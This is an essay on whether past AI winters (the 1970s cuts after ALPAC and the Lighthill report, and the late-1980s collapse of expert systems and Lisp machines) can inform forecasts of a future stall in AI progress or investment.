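# AI winters as evidence about a future stall in AI progress

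## Defining the event to be forecast

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for and interest in artificial intelligence fall sharply after a boom. People usually count two. In the mid-1970s, government sponsors in the United States and Britain cut their support for the field, though some historians deny that this amounted to a winter. In the late 1980s, a young commercial AI industry collapsed while the American military scaled back a large research programme. People who expect AI's present growth to falter often cite these episodes, while others reply that they have little bearing on it. Using them as evidence requires care because the technology that lost funding then differs from the technology being funded now, and because the word "winter" covers several events that need not happen together.

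Researchers began using the name "artificial intelligence" for their field in the mid-1950s, and until about 1990 most of them built programs from hand-written symbols and rules. A programmer wrote down facts about a small domain and rules for combining them, and the program searched through possible steps until it reached a goal. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis, could answer typed English questions about little besides a simulated table of coloured blocks. The commercial products of the 1980s were expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules from human specialists to a narrow task. The best known, XCON, started with 480 rules for configuring orders of Digital Equipment Corporation's computers.

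In deep learning, the basis of current systems, nobody writes the rules. Engineers set up a network of simple numerical units in many layers, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the network's outputs fit a very large body of examples. Such networks existed throughout the earlier period, but the historian Thomas Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, recalls that the major textbooks of the time dealt entirely with symbolic methods and that one of them dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Neural networks came back into favour only in the 2010s.

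### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" dates from the height of the expert-system boom. At its 1984 annual meeting in Austin, Texas, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a session on the worry that expectations had run too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of that session, published in AI Magazine. In it, Roger Schank of Yale says that an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency and the largest funder of early AI, had complained to him of having more money than there were researchers to spend it on.

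Drew McDermott, also of Yale, opened by sketching a worst case for five years ahead. In it, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail to roll. Japan's Fifth Generation, a state-backed project to build a new kind of computer, makes no progress, and the Japanese government gets out of computing. Every start-up fails, and large corporate sponsors such as Texas Instruments and Schlumberger lose interest. A backlash then cuts off money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people already called this condition the "AI Winter". The name alluded to nuclear winter, the global cooling that people feared soot from a nuclear war would cause. He did not think the scenario was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

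Later accounts of the panel differ from the transcript. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits the phrase "AI winter" to Schank and Marvin Minsky. It also repeats a description by Daniel Crevier, a Canadian AI researcher, of a domino effect in which cynicism spreads from researchers to the mass media and then to funding bodies. Minsky was not on the panel, and Drew McDermott introduces the phrase in the transcript, attributing it to unnamed others. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about big business. He said corporations were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. The discrepancy matters to forecasters because it affects whether they should watch the newspapers or disappointed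 corporate buyers.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He considered four expectations that customers might set too high: which tasks AI systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects would succeed, and how well the finished systems would perform. He argued that customers who found themselves wrong on any of these would become better informed and carry on. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State foresaw an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. Ron Ohlander of DARPA described a range of outcomes, from unabated growth, through a shake-out of firms, to a return to the conditions of four or five years earlier, with Drew McDermott's winter at the far end. He expected the shake-out, and thought that government funding would hold and probably rise. The actual outcome by the end of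 the decade was close to the worst case.

Ohlander reasoned from what he knew of the government programmes. He found the people who ran them level-headed, and he knew that the head of his agency backed the work. When someone in the audience reminded him that DARPA had sharply cut speech-understanding research in the 1970s, he put the chances of a repeat at "nil". A mathematician in the audience reasoned from other fields. He said that most areas of high technology go through boom and bust, as aerospace had after Sputnik and as mathematics had in the 1960s, when a shortage of PhDs turned into a glut within a few years. He thought AI was in a boom "with a potential bust coming". The mathematician's forecast turned out to be closer. One anecdote proves very little, but the two men were using different methods, and psychologists had already described the difference.

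### Reference-class forecasting

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. They reported that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. This often leads to optimism. A builder who considers strikes, late deliveries and bad weather one at a time may rightly judge each unlikely but overlook that at least one will probably occur.

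Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for using the neglected information. Flyvbjerg (2006) describes three steps in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. The forecaster first chooses a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast from. The forecaster then finds the distribution of outcomes in that class. For an event that either happens or does not, this is the base rate, the frequency of the event per case or per year. Finally, the forecaster places the new case in that distribution, adjusting for any known differences from the past cases.

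Flyvbjerg retells a story of Kahneman's about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' individual guesses of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall comparable teams at the same stage. About 40 per cent of those teams had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. When asked how his own team compared, he judged it slightly below average. Those teams' record therefore suggested that the work would take seven years or more, with a large chance that it would never be finished. The team finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

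How far to move away from the class average is a question that Kahneman and Tversky answered with a formula:

corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive forecast − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past forecasts of this type and the outcomes. In their example, a publisher's expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The expert believes he can pick the better-selling of two manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough estimate of ρ, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. An expert with no predictive skill should forecast the average of 4,000.

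This method is hard to apply to AI winters at every step. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for real comparison, but there are at most two past AI booms to include. Widening the class to investment booms in general adds cases that are less similar. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2013), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, say that identifying the right class "involves both art and science". Their example of an easy case is a rail project planned in the usual way, for which a planner would readily find a class, but AI booms have no comparable set of precedents. Nor does anyone have a record of winter forecasts long enough to estimate ρ, so the size of the final adjustment is a matter of judgement. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are essentially unique (one of their examples was the demand for nuclear energy in the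 year 2000), and Flyvbjerg concedes that the method can miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial remedy, which is to change the units. Development projects in different technologies are much easier to compare by percentage cost overrun than by cost. Similarly, proportional falls in AI can be compared across periods even though sums of money from 1987 are hard to compare with today's, which is a good reason to define the event in fractions.

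### Four quantities

The definition also has to specify what the fractions are fractions of. Drew McDermott's scenario conflated at least four quantities, and each can fall without the others.

Share prices reflect what investors expect AI companies to earn. They can drop by a third in a few weeks because investors' mood or interest rates change, while companies go on building the data centres they ordered the year before. Spending is what firms and governments pay in a year for chips, buildings, salaries and grants. Research activity is how many people work on AI problems and how much they discover. The rate of capability progress is how much better the best systems become each year.

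Some of these have already diverged in the older record. Haigh points out that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, so participation in the field was rising during the supposed first winter. In the late 1980s DARPA's work on speech recognition progressed well while the programme around it shrank. Changes in terminology also make a decline harder to measure. At the 1984 panel a visitor from a Fortune 50 company said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI", and researchers on neural networks worked for years under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. In the Google data that Haigh uses, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often by 2010 as they had at the peak, but part of that decline came from the work going by other names.

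Spending and progress can likewise move in different directions. Suppose yearly spending on compute, the calculation used to train and run models, falls by a third while better methods halve the compute needed for a given result. The smaller budget would then achieve what used to take a third more than the original budget, so systems could keep improving. Conversely, budgets could grow while models barely improve.

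### Stall, scaling plateau and investment bust

A stall here means that AI capabilities improve at less than half their earlier rate for at least two years. Capabilities can still improve considerably during a stall. If the length of the tasks that a system can complete had been doubling every six months, half that rate would mean doubling every year, or growing fourfold in two years instead of sixteenfold. Any slower growth over those two years would be a stall, although many users might not notice it.

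A scaling plateau is a stall that occurs because adding computing power and data no longer yields much better models, even though money to buy more of both is available. An investment bust is a fall of at least a third in yearly spending on AI within two years. If spending were $300 billion, it would have to fall to $200 billion or less. Spending that stops growing does not qualify, nor does a fall in share prices alone. Ohlander's shake-out, in which weak firms fail but total spending holds up, would not be a bust. His retreat to the position of four or five years earlier would qualify in any field that had been growing fast, since a budget that has risen by 30 per cent a year for four years must fall by about 65 per cent to return to its starting level.

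These thresholds are judgment calls, since no theory singles out a half, a third or two years. Two years is long enough that one disappointing model or one bad budget round wouldn't count as a stall, and a third is more than most budgets normally vary. Milder thresholds would make the event more common and raise the forecast probability, so forecasters should set them before looking at the odds. They should choose the baseline with the same care, because an average year looks like a stall when compared with an exceptional one. The measure of progress also needs care, because scores on a test that the best systems have nearly mastered will level off even if those systems keep improving at other tasks.

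A stall and a bust can each cause the other. Investors who see a plateau may withdraw, and laboratories that lose funding may slow down. When both happen within a few months of each other, their order is some evidence of which caused the other, though investors sometimes withdraw early because they expect bad results.

A pause that developers or governments choose is a different event from a winter, even if it lasts long enough to count as a stall. Work slows in a winter because backers stop believing it will repay them, whereas they may believe in it more than ever when someone with the power to impose a pause does so out of fear of the consequences or to allow time for precautions. DARPA's officials also made choices when they cut budgets, but they were declining to fund work, not restraining work that others would gladly finance. At the 1984 panel, Mitchell Waldrop of Science magazine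 said that the public's exaggerated fears were as strong as its exaggerated hopes, and he urged researchers to take a position on surveillance and lost jobs. But in the scenarios that McDermott and Ohlander described, the danger to the field came from disappointment.

The frequency of past winters is no guide to the chance of a deliberate pause, which needs its own estimate. Some cases will be mixed. A company might cite safety when its newest model performed worse than it had hoped, or a government's restrictions might scare off investors. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether investors and customers would return promptly if the restriction were lifted.

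## Establishing what was cut in the 1970s, and why

In the 1960s a few laboratories did most of the world's AI research, and very few public bodies funded it. ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, according to Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford, and by the 1970s Carnegie Mellon was also a large recipient. The National Science Foundation, the American civilian research agency, made few grants for computing research. In Britain the main sponsor was the Science Research Council (SRC), and the most important group was at the University of Edinburgh.

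ARPA gave these laboratories money without formal competitive review and without asking for specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first director of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He funded MIT generously, went back there to run a project that ARPA paid for, and later returned to ARPA for a second term. The same informal system produced time-sharing, computer graphics and the beginnings of the Internet, so ARPA had some reason to be satisfied. But it also meant that one or two officials could put most of AI researchers' funding at risk by changing their minds. Haigh adds that these researchers needed large, expensive computers and had produced little of commercial value that might have attracted other sponsors.

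### Machine translation, 1966

The first large cut was to machine translation, which had its own research groups and sponsors. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. American agencies wanted to read Soviet documents quickly, and they spent about $20 million on machine translation over the following decade.

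In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review progress in machine translation for the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired its seven members, who included researchers with experience of machine translation. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It recommended research on linguistics, ways to judge translations and aids for human translators. The agencies then drastically cut their spending on machine translation.

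The committee had compared machine translation with human translation, which customers could already buy. A program that needed a person to correct its output had to save more in that person's time than it cost to run, and the programs of 1966 did not. The sponsors therefore had a financial reason to stop, even if they believed that machine translation would work eventually. The damage was mostly limited to machine translation, since ARPA kept funding AI at MIT and Stanford.

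### The Lighthill report

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council (SRC), wrote to Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, who agreed to give an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill read and corresponded for about two months, billed the Council for 39 days' work, and finished in July 1972. The Council published his paper in 1973 with replies from four British scientists, in a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

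Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A, "Advanced Automation", covered programs meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, proving theorems or working out chemical structures. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system, which he counted as part of biology and psychology. Category B, which stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", lay between them. It covered general work on problem-solving, language and hand-eye coordination, usually in a small artificial setting such as a table of blocks. Researchers defended this work as a source of ideas for both automation and brain science.

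He found respectable though disappointing progress in A and C, and thought B had largely failed. Without B, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field. Engineers could take on the work on automation and biologists the work on the brain, and the Council would not need to support a separate discipline connecting them.

His main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. Suppose a program has to plan ten steps, with ten choices at each. There are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible paths. A computer that checked a million paths a second, far more than an AI laboratory could manage in 1972, would take nearly three hours to check them all. A twenty-step plan has 10²⁰ possible paths, which would take the same computer about three million years. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a thousand times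 faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

Knowledge of the problem can reduce the number of choices. If a program can discard eight of the ten options at every step, it has 1,024 paths left to check for a ten-step plan and about a million for a twenty-step plan, which the imaginary computer could check in a second. AI researchers called this knowledge heuristic. But a person had to supply it to the programs of the time, and knowledge that helps with chess is useless in chemistry. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded when programmers had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, and that general-purpose programs were disappointing everywhere.

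He cited DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, as a success of the narrow kind. Chess programs, after about 25 years of work, played like good English club players and lost easily to masters. Their strength came from speed and from a human-written formula for judging positions. He compared AI with ordinary engineering, citing an automatic landing system that a British company had built with conventional control methods. Regulators had required convincing evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings.

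Lighthill knew that SHRDLU, Winograd's program for conversing about blocks, had revived many researchers' hopes, and he discussed it in a postscript. He admired the work but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for slow conversation about a tabletop. He expected a combinatorial explosion to defeat the method on wider subjects, which would involve many more objects, meanings and possible interpretations.

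Much of this has held up well. Lighthill reported that those who had studied the work generally believed nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn and manage a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. He was less accurate about how far narrow methods could go. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by combining very fast search with a formula of the kind he had described. He had identified a real limit on the programs of 1972, but it didn't follow that the Council should stop funding attempts to overcome it.

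### The replies and the debate

The four published replies were divided. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the B should stand for basic research. He said this work had its own aim, to find and formally describe the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, and he doubted that automation or brain modelling could flourish without it. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who led one of the Edinburgh groups, criticised Lighthill only for attaching more importance to the brain's hardware than to its software. Donald Michie, the founder of AI research at Edinburgh, opposed Lighthill and asked for more money.

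John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and had named the field, published a separate response, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He observed that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and mentioned many authors but no specific papers. McCarthy thought the three categories left out what most AI researchers believed they were doing. He also said that people in the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He had good grounds for saying this, because he had proposed a way for chess programs to skip lines of play that could not affect the choice of move. At best, that method lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same effort. It does not stop the combinatorial explosion, though, and McCarthy could not point to a general-purpose program that had overcome it.

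Lighthill, Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory held a BBC television debate at the Royal Institution in London in May or June 1973 (records differ). Its title was "The general purpose robot is a mirage", and Lighthill defended that view against the other three. American researchers protested by letter. Nils Nilsson and ten others from institutions including MIT and Stanford wrote to Flowers in May, and Charles Rosen of SRI, a research institute in California, wrote in June. By then the most important decision about Edinburgh had already gone against Michie.

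### What happened in the British laboratories

Michie's Department of Machine Intelligence lost its robot project. The robot, Freddy II, could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a wooden model, one of the more advanced demonstrations of the time. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, dates the axing of the project to February 1973, two months before the SRC published the report. The university's history, *Code, Cognition and Edinburgh*, dates Freddy II to 1973–1976, so the robot may have remained in use after the project lost its support. Michie says most of the researchers who lost their livelihoods went abroad. He is openly bitter in this account about losing his own programme.

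The other Edinburgh groups fared differently. According to Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, a university review in 1974 led the university to merge its AI groups into one department under Bernard Meltzer, whose own group had worked on automated reasoning. The university put Michie in a separate research unit, and Longuet-Higgins chose to move to Sussex. Jim Howe, who had led the fourth group, took over the merged department in 1977. Unlike its predecessors, the new department taught undergraduates, but it had only four academic staff in 1983, when a new government programme began to rescue it.

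Sussex and Essex also kept AI research going, so it is too strong to say, as people often do, that Lighthill's report ended AI in Britain. The country lost its leading robotics project and some of its best researchers, and for about a decade it had no large national programme. But British funders kept paying for some kinds of AI, and the university itself was responsible for much of the Edinburgh reorganisation.

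### Why the SRC asked Lighthill

Lighthill said the Council asked for his report because it had received a growing number of applications for AI research and needed a general view of the field. The Council was also under other pressures. Edinburgh wanted the SRC to buy it a DEC-10, the American computer that most US AI laboratories used, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the Council's worries about cost. Howe emphasizes personal conflict. Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to understand the mind. The SRC had learned of their disagreements, and Gregory left in 1970.

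Haigh goes further, writing that Lighthill was commissioned "with the specific intent of justifying the withdrawal of funding" for Michie's laboratory. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Agar draws on Lighthill's and Michie's papers to make a more limited claim, that the Council gave the apparently independent review a "preliminary steer". He also traces Lighthill's criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. On this reading, Flowers could have expected a sceptical answer without dictating one.

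Other evidence supports the idea of a steer. Michie points out that a June 1972 review by the SRC's own computing committee marked machine intelligence for increased support. Flowers commissioned Lighthill personally, outside that process, and the Council's formal policy still favoured expansion when Michie's project lost its money. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill said that his report had allowed Edinburgh's main AI work to proceed well "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was plainly content with that result, but his satisfaction ten years later is weak evidence of what Flowers intended in 1971. The published report cannot settle the matter either, because Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research. The idea of a steer is well supported, but Haigh's stronger claim needs better proof, though it may be right.

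Lighthill's report matters less as a cause of the cuts if the Council already wanted to be rid of an expensive and quarrelsome laboratory. His technical criticisms would then have given it respectable grounds for a decision it might have taken anyway. Agar notes an irony in Lighthill's map of the field, which is so similar to one of Michie's that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken it from him, directly or indirectly. Michie's map, in a report for the Council published in 1965, showed the field as a dumbbell with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them.

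### Military relevance in the United States

American researchers lost funding for reasons that began before the Lighthill report was commissioned. During the Vietnam War, many members of Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities. This concern led to a restriction usually called the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield.

Writers disagree about the law's date. Haigh puts it in 1973 and links it to ARPA's change of name, while other accounts give 1969. The original restriction is Section 203 of the military procurement authorisation act for fiscal year 1970, which became law in November 1969. It barred the use of the act's funds for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule covered the whole Defense Department, including ARPA. The next year's act, of October 1970,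 replaced it with a weaker rule, which required only that the Secretary of Defense see a potential relationship to a military function. ARPA changed its name in March 1972. So Congress had demanded military relevance for more than three years by 1973, whatever it added that year.

The amendment is a poor explanation on its own, because its strict wording lasted only a year and ARPA began an ambitious speech programme in 1971. The amendment's effect on the agency's habits probably mattered more. Officials who expected questions from Congress wanted a military reason for each project and attached more conditions to funding. Responsibility for basic research shifted towards the National Science Foundation, which had never supported AI on ARPA's scale.

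George Heilmeier made these demands much more specific when he became DARPA's director in 1975. He expected anyone proposing a project to explain, without jargon, what they were trying to do, how people did it already, what was new in their approach, and who would care if it worked. They also had to say how much it would cost, how long it would take, and what tests along the way and at the end would show whether it had succeeded. Laboratories that had received money for broad programmes of basic research found these questions hard to answer. Heilmeier wanted AI work on recognisable military problems, such as reading Morse code through interference and interpreting sonar signals. Licklider, then in his second term at the computing office, warned leading researchers in 1975 that DARPA now wanted work that a military user was waiting for.

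Some officials were also tired of broken promises. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who had been a student at Stanford, later told Daniel Crevier that his colleagues had promised too much to win their first contracts and then felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal. He recalled people at DARPA saying that some researchers would be "taught a lesson" by having their $2 million-a-year contracts cut to almost nothing. This is one man's secondhand recollection, so it doesn't show how many contracts DARPA cut for that reason. It does suggest that the demand for military relevance let impatient officials act on a grievance they already had.

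### Speech understanding, 1971–76

The Speech Understanding Research programme allows a closer check on the claim that AI lost its funding because it missed its targets, since researchers wrote down the programme's targets before it began. A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon did this in 1971, and ARPA then spent about $3 million a year for five years. Three teams demonstrated systems at the end: Carnegie Mellon, which had two; the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman; and System Development Corporation, working with SRI.

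The best was Harpy, one of Carnegie Mellon's two systems. Its task was to answer spoken requests for documents.

| Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Connected speech from many cooperative speakers | Connected speech from five speakers |
| A quiet room and a good microphone | A computer terminal room and a close-talking microphone |
| Slight adjustment for each speaker | 20 to 30 training sentences for each speaker |
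| A vocabulary of 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| An artificial grammar and a restricted task | Document retrieval, with about 33 possible next words on average |
| Fewer than 10 per cent errors of meaning | About 5 per cent |
| A few times real time on a computer running 100 million instructions per second | About 28 million instructions for each second of speech |

Harpy met or beat the target on most of these measures, though its five speakers arguably fell short of the "many" required. The speed target was set for a computer much faster than any the researchers had. Such a machine would have processed a second of speech in less than a third of a second, but the laboratory's PDP-10 took more than a minute.

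Harpy did well because its designers had restricted what a user could say. They combined the grammar, the vocabulary and the possible pronunciations into one large network, in which every path from start to finish was an acceptable sentence. As the sound came in, the program compared it with many paths at once and dropped those that matched much worse than the best one. The grammar did the most to limit the number of word sequences the program had to consider. If any of 1,011 words could follow any other, there would be about a quadrillion five-word sequences. With an average of 33 choices at each point, there are about 39 million, and the program needed to follow only a small share of them.

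DARPA did not fund the follow-on programme that the researchers wanted. According to some histories, it cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract in 1974, but the demonstrations of 1976 show that the original programme ran for its full five years. The sponsors had reasonable objections to continuing. Users had to stay within the artificial grammar, and nobody knew how to relax it without a large increase in errors and computing time. The systems built by Bolt, Beranek and Newman and by System Development Corporation, which used less restrictive grammars, understood fewer than half of their test sentences. DARPA officials had also hoped for a system that could take commands from a pilot, and some felt that the researchers had promised one. The written targets specified cooperative speakers in a quiet room, conditions very different from those in a cockpit.

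The researchers had therefore delivered much of what they had agreed to in 1971, but by 1976 their sponsor was judging them by a different standard. Heilmeier wanted something the armed forces could use, and a slow system with a tiny artificial language did not qualify. An audience member raised this cut at the 1984 panel.

### Weighing the causes

Missed promises damaged the field. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that machines would be technically able to do any human job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. As late as 1972, Lighthill was receiving letters from respected scientists who thought human-level general intelligence was possible in the 1980s. Such forecasts gave sponsors a standard that almost no real result could meet. But they cannot explain the timing of the cuts, because the most extravagant predictions were more than a decade old by then. Freddy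 and Harpy also lost their funding while they were among the field's better achievements.

The technical limits mattered more than researchers admitted in their replies to Lighthill. During the 1970s computer scientists developed a theory of which problems become unmanageable as they grow, and Haigh cites the discovery that many of the central problems in AI were among them. A method that worked on a table of blocks could fail in a real room for reasons that more money would not quickly fix. Neural network research had run into its own limit, which Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* made widely known in 1969. If general-purpose programs had been improving rapidly, Lighthill would have had a much weaker case and Heilmeier fewer reasons to object.

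Yet AI had the same limits throughout the 1960s, when ARPA was generous. The changes around 1970 were mostly on the sponsors' side. Congress wanted the military out of basic research, the SRC was worried about the cost of a divided laboratory, and DARPA got a director who asked for uses and deadlines. None of these changes required a new discovery about AI, and the American ones affected other sciences too. Haigh doubts whether Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory set off an international collapse, or whether the field as a whole shrank at all.

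The most plausible account is that technical limits left the laboratories vulnerable to cuts, and politics determined which ones lost money and when. Because their programs did not scale up, the laboratories had no products to sell and no strong answer when a sponsor asked what the work was for. Machine translation is the exception, since ALPAC's cost comparison is nearly enough to explain that cut without any change in the political mood. At Edinburgh and DARPA's laboratories, different people in charge could have delayed the cuts by several years or made them smaller, even with the same technology.

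## Establishing what collapsed after 1987, and why

The laboratories that lost funding in the 1970s had almost nothing to sell, but by the mid-1980s AI had paying customers, so the next bust ruined companies as well as cutting research budgets. Start-ups sold expert systems, tools for building them, and special computers to run the tools. Governments in Japan, the United States and Europe funded research programmes that relied partly on the same technology. Between 1986 and 1993 most of the start-ups closed, shrank or stopped describing their products as AI, and the American military moved its money to other kinds of computing.

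### How an expert system works

An expert system has a rule base, which is a list of if-then statements about one subject, and an inference engine, a program that works out which statements apply to the case at hand. An imaginary system for checking computer orders might have three rules:

- Controller rule: if the order includes a disk drive and no disk controller, add a disk controller.
- Cabinet rule: if the order has more circuit boards than the main cabinet has slots, and no expansion cabinet, add an expansion cabinet.
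- Power rule: if the order includes an expansion cabinet and only one power supply, add another power supply.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose cabinet is already full. At first only the controller rule applies, so the engine adds a controller. The controller is a circuit board and the cabinet has no room for it, so the cabinet rule adds an expansion cabinet. The power rule then adds a power supply. The engine goes through the list again, finds that no rule applies, and stops. If it keeps a record of the rules it used, an engineer who doubts that the customer needs two power supplies can trace the extra one back to the disk drive.

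The people who wrote such rules were called knowledge engineers. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how they interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialist whenever a chain of rules led to a wrong answer. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum's group wrote Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and then removed the medical rules to leave Emycin, an empty "shell" that other people could fill with rules about another subject. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal the judgement of a highly skilled professional. Start-ups could also sell shells, writing one engine and leaving each customer to supply the rules.

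The trouble came later, when the subject matter changed. For example, if the manufacturer brings out a disk drive with a built-in controller, the controller rule adds a part nobody needs, and the other two rules may then add a needless cabinet and power supply. Because the system cannot learn the exception by itself, someone has to notice the mistake, find its source, write an exception, and check that it hasn't caused errors in other orders.

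This work can grow faster than the rule base, because any two rules might interfere with each other. Three rules make three pairs, XCON's original 480 rules make 114,960, and doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, but whoever changes a rule has to know which ones do, and the person who wrote the rule may have left.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

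XCON, which Digital Equipment used for orders of its VAX computers, was the example of an expert system in nearly every textbook and magazine. It replaced a long process of review and testing and, according to the usual account, shortened deliveries by months. Digital claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Haigh reports that by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and supporting software of its internal expert systems.

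On those figures, XCON was still a bargain. If each of the 59 team members cost Digital $100,000 a year, a generous guess for 1989, the team cost about $6 million, or 15 per cent of the claimed annual saving. Some other histories give $40 million as the total saving over six years, which would be less than $7 million a year and leave very little after paying a team of that size. The annual figure is more common in detailed accounts, but it is Digital's own estimate, and Digital had an interest in reporting a large number because it sold computers to companies that might want expert systems of their own.

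Even the favourable version was a poor guide for other buyers. Digital could spread the cost of its specialists across a great many orders, each with many parts. A company that stood to save $1 million a year would have lost money once it needed more than ten specialists at the same assumed cost. Customers had bought the software to reduce their need for scarce experts, but found they had to hire AI specialists, who were also scarce, to maintain it. The boom made this worse by driving up those specialists' wages.

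### Why few systems went into use

Phillips (1999) interviewed more than twenty people connected with the industry for an MIT thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*. The thesis describes companies that had expected to sell shells like ordinary packaged software, with a little training for the buyer. The shells turned out to be too complicated for most corporate computing departments, so suppliers such as Teknowledge and Carnegie Group had to send their own people to finish the job. This changed the economics of the business, because a consulting company has to hire more consultants to earn more, while a software company can sell another copy at almost no cost. Investors who had paid for a software company kept pressing for products.

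Many shells also ran in Lisp, the language most American AI researchers preferred, but customers' records usually sat in databases and programs written in other languages. An expert system that judged loan applications, for instance, would need the applicant's account history, so somebody had to build and maintain a connection between the two systems. Few corporate programmers knew Lisp, and those who did could ask for high salaries. Phillips concludes that very few expert systems of the 1980s went into regular use, although many companies built prototypes.

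Her interviewees were explaining their own failures a decade later, and founders may prefer to blame bad marketing rather than a bad product. But the differences between companies support her point about Lisp. Neuron Data used standard languages from the start and did better than Teknowledge or Gold Hill, which were slow to switch.

Excitement about AI had meanwhile brought in buyers with no clear use for it. Peter Hart, who co-founded one of the AI start-ups, recalled that new ones seemed to appear every week. Phillips cites a 1986 study for the accountants Coopers & Lybrand in which most executives at financial firms showed little enthusiasm for expert systems, but a sizeable share said the technology might be too important to their strategy for them to stay out. Such demand can disappear quickly, because a company that buys a system to keep up with its rivals has no reason to continue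 buying once they lose interest.

### The Lisp machine business

Lisp machines began at MIT as a way to run large AI programs, which needed far more memory than the PDP-10, the shared computer that many AI laboratories used, could address. Lisp stores both data and programs as linked lists, and each link holds two memory addresses, one for an item and one for the next link. The PDP-10 packed both addresses into a single 36-bit word, which left 18 bits for each, enough to distinguish 2¹⁸, or 262,144, locations.

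Tom Knight and his colleagues at MIT therefore designed a computer for Lisp, with room for larger programs and a processor dedicated to one programmer. Its instructions also suited the language better. *Symbolics, Inc*, a history by Graylin, Kjolaas and other MIT students, cites a short program that took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on Knight's machine. People from the laboratory founded two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), in 1980 to sell the design. By 1986 the market was worth about $200 million a year, according to Phillips, with Symbolics holding 58 per cent and LMI 13 per cent. Texas Instruments and Xerox had most of the rest.

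Lisp machines were excellent for writing programs. Russell Noftsker, the head of Symbolics, claimed that a Lisp programmer could be ten times as productive on one as on a VAX. But general-purpose workstations were getting better and cheaper. In 1988 a machine in Symbolics's main range cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun workstation that could run Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000.

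If Noftsker was even partly right, a Symbolics machine was worth an extra $22,000 for a skilled programmer. The expense made much less sense for people who only had to run the finished program, since they didn't need the better programming tools. Putting the program on a hundred desks would have cost at least $3.6 million with Symbolics machines and about $1.4 million with the cheapest Suns, which could also do other work. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Graylin and colleagues that Symbolics had doomed itself from the beginning by ignoring this market. They infer that the company would probably have run into trouble even without a general slump in AI.

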